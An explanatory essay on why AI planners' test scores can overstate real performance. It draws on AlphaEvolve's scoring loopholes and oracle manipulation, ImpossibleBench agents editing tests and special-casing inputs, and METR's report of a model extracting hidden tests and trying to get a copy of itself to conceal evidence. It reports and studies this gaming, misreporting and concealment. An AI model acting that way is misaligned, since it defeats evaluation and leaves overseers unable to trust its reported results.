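Selecting among many drafts can produce a false pass even if the planner knows nothing about the test. Suppose the evaluators approve every good plan and wrongly approve 2 percent of bad ones. If a tenth of the drafts are good, 100 drafts will on average include 10 good plans and about 2 bad ones that pass, so about 15 percent of the approved plans are bad. On a harder task, where only one draft in 100 is good, about two-thirds of the approved plans are bad, even though the evaluators are just as accurate.

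A planner can also learn to exploit simulator errors without recognizing them as errors, but only if it gets feedback from the simulator during training or while revising a draft. In the earlier evaporation example, it would only need feedback showing that plans with a fuller lake scored better.

Deliberate fitting requires more knowledge, because the planner has to know or guess what the test contains. It then writes a plan that works in the tested cases without trying to make it work elsewhere, as in the memorizing plan. The planner might do this because its training rewarded passing tests and led it to treat passing as the task, which doesn't require a secret goal.

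| Route | What the planner must know | What would expose the false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among many drafts | Nothing about the test | Fresh scenarios |
| Learned use of simulator error | How its plans scored | A simulator with different errors, or a trial in the real system |
| Deliberate fitting | What the test contains | Scenarios the planner could not have anticipated, and inspection of the plan |

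### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has exploited errors in its own tests. In AlphaEvolve, a large language model rewrites computer programs, and a separate program runs and scores each new version. The language model then rewrites some of the higher-scoring versions again. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring instead of genuine solutions.

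The first problem researchers tried with AlphaEvolve was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The scoring program measured the overlap by numerical integration. On each attempt, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. A curve that equals 1 at those points and 0 almost everywhere else has an estimated area of 1 and a true area of nearly 0. The points work like the scenarios in an ensemble, because the score depends only on what happens at those points.

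Georgiev and colleagues did not go back to this problem, but they say they would now allow only functions made of steps with a fixed width and a limited height. Such a function can't have narrow spikes between the points. AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on several similar problems under this restriction.

The researchers did repair the scoring on another problem, which asks how few triangles a large network can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks. The scoring program plotted each one as a point on a chart of triangles against links, joined neighboring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, where a smaller area was better. AlphaEvolve soon achieved an area smaller than the true minimum.

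The mistake was to connect the points with straight lines, which can fall below the true minimum. A large network with half of all possible links can have almost no triangles, while one with two-thirds of them must have at least 22.2 percent of all possible triangles. Halfway between these points, the straight line gives 11.1 percent, but the true minimum is 11.9 percent. The true curve bulges above the line in places like this, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. It exploited the mistake even though Georgiev and colleagues had not given it a description of the problem.

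Their fix uses known limits on how fast the true curve can change. Removing links can't raise the minimum number of triangles, and adding 1 percent of all possible links raises the minimum by at most about 3 percent of all possible triangles. From each point, the new scoring program draws a level line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, then measures the area below all of these lines. With only the two points above, it would give 22.2 percent at the halfway point, which is too high instead of too low. A gap between points now makes the score worse, and AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. Planners who estimate results between simulated scenarios could likewise assume the worst result that known physical limits allow.

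Another loophole is especially relevant to open agencies because it involved a weak AI evaluator. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It lost 1 unit each time it looked up a function's value at a point, and 10 units each time it questioned an "oracle", a second language model that was given the function and instructions not to reveal it. Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on about a hundred functions to avoid overfitting. This required so many calls to the oracle that they could afford only a very cheap model.

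AlphaEvolve's programs came to phrase their questions so that the oracle revealed the function. One reply, for example, included the formula 1/(x + 6) in a remark that it was straightforward to decide whether the function was periodic. Using a hundred functions did not prevent this, because the weakness was in the oracle rather than in any particular function. Georgiev and colleagues then counted any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". This worked better, but the oracle was often wrong about complex functions. The final programs performed better than those that couldn't consult a language model, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

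On other problems, the researchers blocked loopholes in advance. For example, when they looked for seven long cylinders that all touch one another, they required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube. Otherwise the search could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders. Somebody has to anticipate the loophole, though, and stricter checks can be slow. For one problem, the researchers had a fast check with rounded arithmetic, which they call leaky, and a slower, more reliable check with exact fractions.

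A surprisingly good result can also be genuine. AlphaEvolve's results on a problem about polynomials contradicted what the researchers believed was the complete answer. When they examined its polynomials, they realized they had overlooked the consequences of one of the problem's conditions. They proposed two new inequalities from its results, and another mathematician later proved both.

### Solutions that worked beyond the tested cases

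When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a solution for every size of a problem, they scored each program on many sizes at once. They often showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small sizes, because they found that giving it less data led to more general ideas.

This worked well for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction and which mathematicians try to make as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction that works for infinitely many prime numbers, although the scoring program could test only some of them. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof for one of the constructions, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could verify. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. A proof removes doubt about the untested cases, but nobody can prove that a reservoir rule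 will work in every future.

Results were more mixed on a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which as few rectangular tiles as possible must be placed on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. For n = 36, an easy method uses 70 tiles and the best uses 45. The prompt specified a program that works for every n, but Georgiev and colleagues scored the programs only on perfect squares such as 36 and 49.

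AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all perfect squares, including those outside the test. One program that did this was optimal for only some other sizes. The best method for perfect squares differs slightly from the best method for all sizes, and the scores did not reward finding the second. A written instruction to cover every size was not enough, because the test left most sizes out. Adding a few of those sizes to the test might have helped, but adding more perfect squares would not have.

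The tested range can also be too small for the question. In a problem about sums and products of numbers, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than the best known general construction. The researchers attributed this to the size of the sets, which had roughly 30,000 members and were small for this problem. They concluded that the advantage would become negligible for much larger sets, so the scores were accurate but misleading about results beyond the tested range.

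### Controllers trained in simulated worlds

Robotics researchers had already met these problems. They often train a controller by trial and error in simulation, because practice on a real robot is slow and can break it. *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (Muratore, Treede and colleagues, 2018) describes a "simulation optimization bias". A controller trained on a slightly faulty simulator can exploit the faults, and may then damage the real robot.

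Their method trains the controller on an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters, such as masses and friction. It then estimates the remaining bias by comparing the controller with others trained on fresh sets of parameters, and stops training when the estimate is low enough. This resembles the batch method for sample averages described earlier. The method accounts only for simulator errors that someone thought to include, as does varying the evaporation rate in a reservoir simulator.

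In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents on fixed sets of computer-generated levels of a video game, varying the number of levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The agents overfitted even to sets of thousands of levels. Training on more levels reduced the gap between performance on the training levels and on new ones, as did deeper neural networks and standard forms of regularization.

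This kind of overfitting is fairly easy to fix when a generator can supply scenarios with little effort. The pension policies that Chen and Dang trained on simulated markets in 2026 also performed well on new market paths.

### Coding agents and visible tests

Software developers check their code with unit tests, which run it on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An AI coding agent that can read the tests is much like a planner that knows its scenarios. It can write code that solves the general problem, or code that gives the right results only on the tested inputs.

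A pass normally doesn't show which of these the agent did. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore uses tests that no correct program can pass. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. One version changes a single expected value, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 has to return 3. The other requires two different results for the same input. The instructions tell agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they find a flawed one. An agent can pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

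The benchmark has 349 repairs to real software projects and 103 hard programming puzzles, each in two versions, one with a wrong value in a test and one with conflicting tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the software repairs with a wrong value and 54 percent of those with conflicting tests, but on only 2.9 percent of the puzzles with a wrong value.

Some agents edited the tests. In one case, GPT-5 wrote code that made a value count as equal to any text, so the value matched two contradictory answers. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer on the second call. Agents also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, which is the closest equivalent of the memorizing plan. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

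Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions. The following cheating rates are for software repairs with conflicting tests:

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | not given | 55% |
| Strict instructions, with the option to stop and ask for human help | 9% | 12% | much smaller reduction |

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access restored most of the lost performance and prevented them from editing the tests, but they could still write special cases for them. Planners face the same choice when they decide how much of the test scenarios an AI system may see.

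Instructions affected cheating most on the puzzles with conflicting tests. With loose instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time. With the strictest instructions, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the description and also pass every test, which was impossible, so the high rate with that prompt partly reflects a contradictory request. But the rate was just as high with a prompt that did not ask them to pass the tests.

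Agents may cheat at different rates on ordinary tasks, which they can pass honestly. Still, these results show that a pass on a visible test can be weak evidence, and that a second AI system may not notice the cheating. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models review the agents' work, they detected 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on software repairs. In one case, an agent said its change was for "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted this even though the change contradicted the task. AI evaluators in an open agency could make similar mistakes if the system that drafts the plans also explains them.

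### A score that depended on detecting cheating

Hiding a test protects it only if the agent can't access the hidden material. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and reported detecting cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

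METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

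| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A tester who had noticed none of the exploits would have reported the highest figure. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The usual rule could also be too harsh, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

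METR is partly reassured that the misbehavior was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and a model needs this kind of awareness to fit its behavior to a test deliberately. OpenAI also reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

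### Whether greater capability widens the gap

A more capable planner can search more, which usually widens the gap between the chosen plan's score and its real value, but the plan itself can still be better. In the earlier example with 100 plans, the winner scored about 3.5 and had a real value of 1.8. With 10,000 plans of the same kind, the winner would score about 5.4 and have a real value of 2.7. The gap between score and real value would also grow, from 1.8 to 2.7.

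Rare loopholes, however, can make a larger search produce a much worse plan. Suppose one draft in 1,000 exploits a simulator error that gives it a score of 10, although its real value is −5. A search of 100 drafts has about a 10 percent chance of including such a draft, while a search of 10,000 will almost certainly include one and choose it. AlphaEvolve's impossible scores came from loopholes of this kind, and the remedy was to repair the scoring rather than to search less.

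Some evidence suggests that more capable models exploit tests more often. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally had higher cheating rates, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate that METR had detected. But Zhong and colleagues tested only eight models, which differ in training as well as ability. Two newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which suggests that training can weaken the link between capability and cheating. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the study and employs one of its authors.

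Greater capability can also help a model do what people intended. GPT-5, the highest-performing model in the study, and o3 cheated on the puzzles at similar rates under loose instructions, but GPT-5 followed the strictest instructions far better. However, even with strict instructions, GPT-5 still cheated on about half of the software repairs with conflicting tests.

Better knowledge of the world could also narrow the gap. In one classical problem in the AlphaEvolve study, the best function is a bell curve, and the language model proposed it immediately or within two iterations. A conventional optimizer would have produced a list of numbers that approximated the curve at the tested points. Similarly, a planner that understands why a plan works can use a general principle where a blind search would fit details of the scenarios. This benefit may require a strong model, since Georgiev and colleagues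 also found that a cheap language model could not produce the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem.

The open agency example shows how these effects could offset each other. If evaluators wrongly approve 2 percent of bad plans, a planner that raises the share of good drafts from 1 to 10 percent reduces the share of bad plans among those approved from about two-thirds to 15 percent. But if its bad drafts also become more convincing, and 20 percent of them pass, that share rises back to about 64 percent. The result depends on whether the planner's ability to plan improves faster than its ability to satisfy the evaluators.

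These AI studies tested mathematical constructions and computer code. None directly measured how an AI planner's plans, optimized on one ensemble of possible futures, perform in others. Researchers could measure this with the reservoir or lake models. They could give the same AI planner only the scores of its plans, then the full scenarios, then the simulator's code as well, and test the resulting plans on fresh scenarios and a second simulator.

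If plans did worse on fresh scenarios even when the planner saw only scores, selection would be enough to explain the loss. If the loss grew when the planner could also see the scenarios, the planner would probably be fitting its plans to them. Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger planners, each given the same number of drafts, would separate the effect of capability from the effect of more search.
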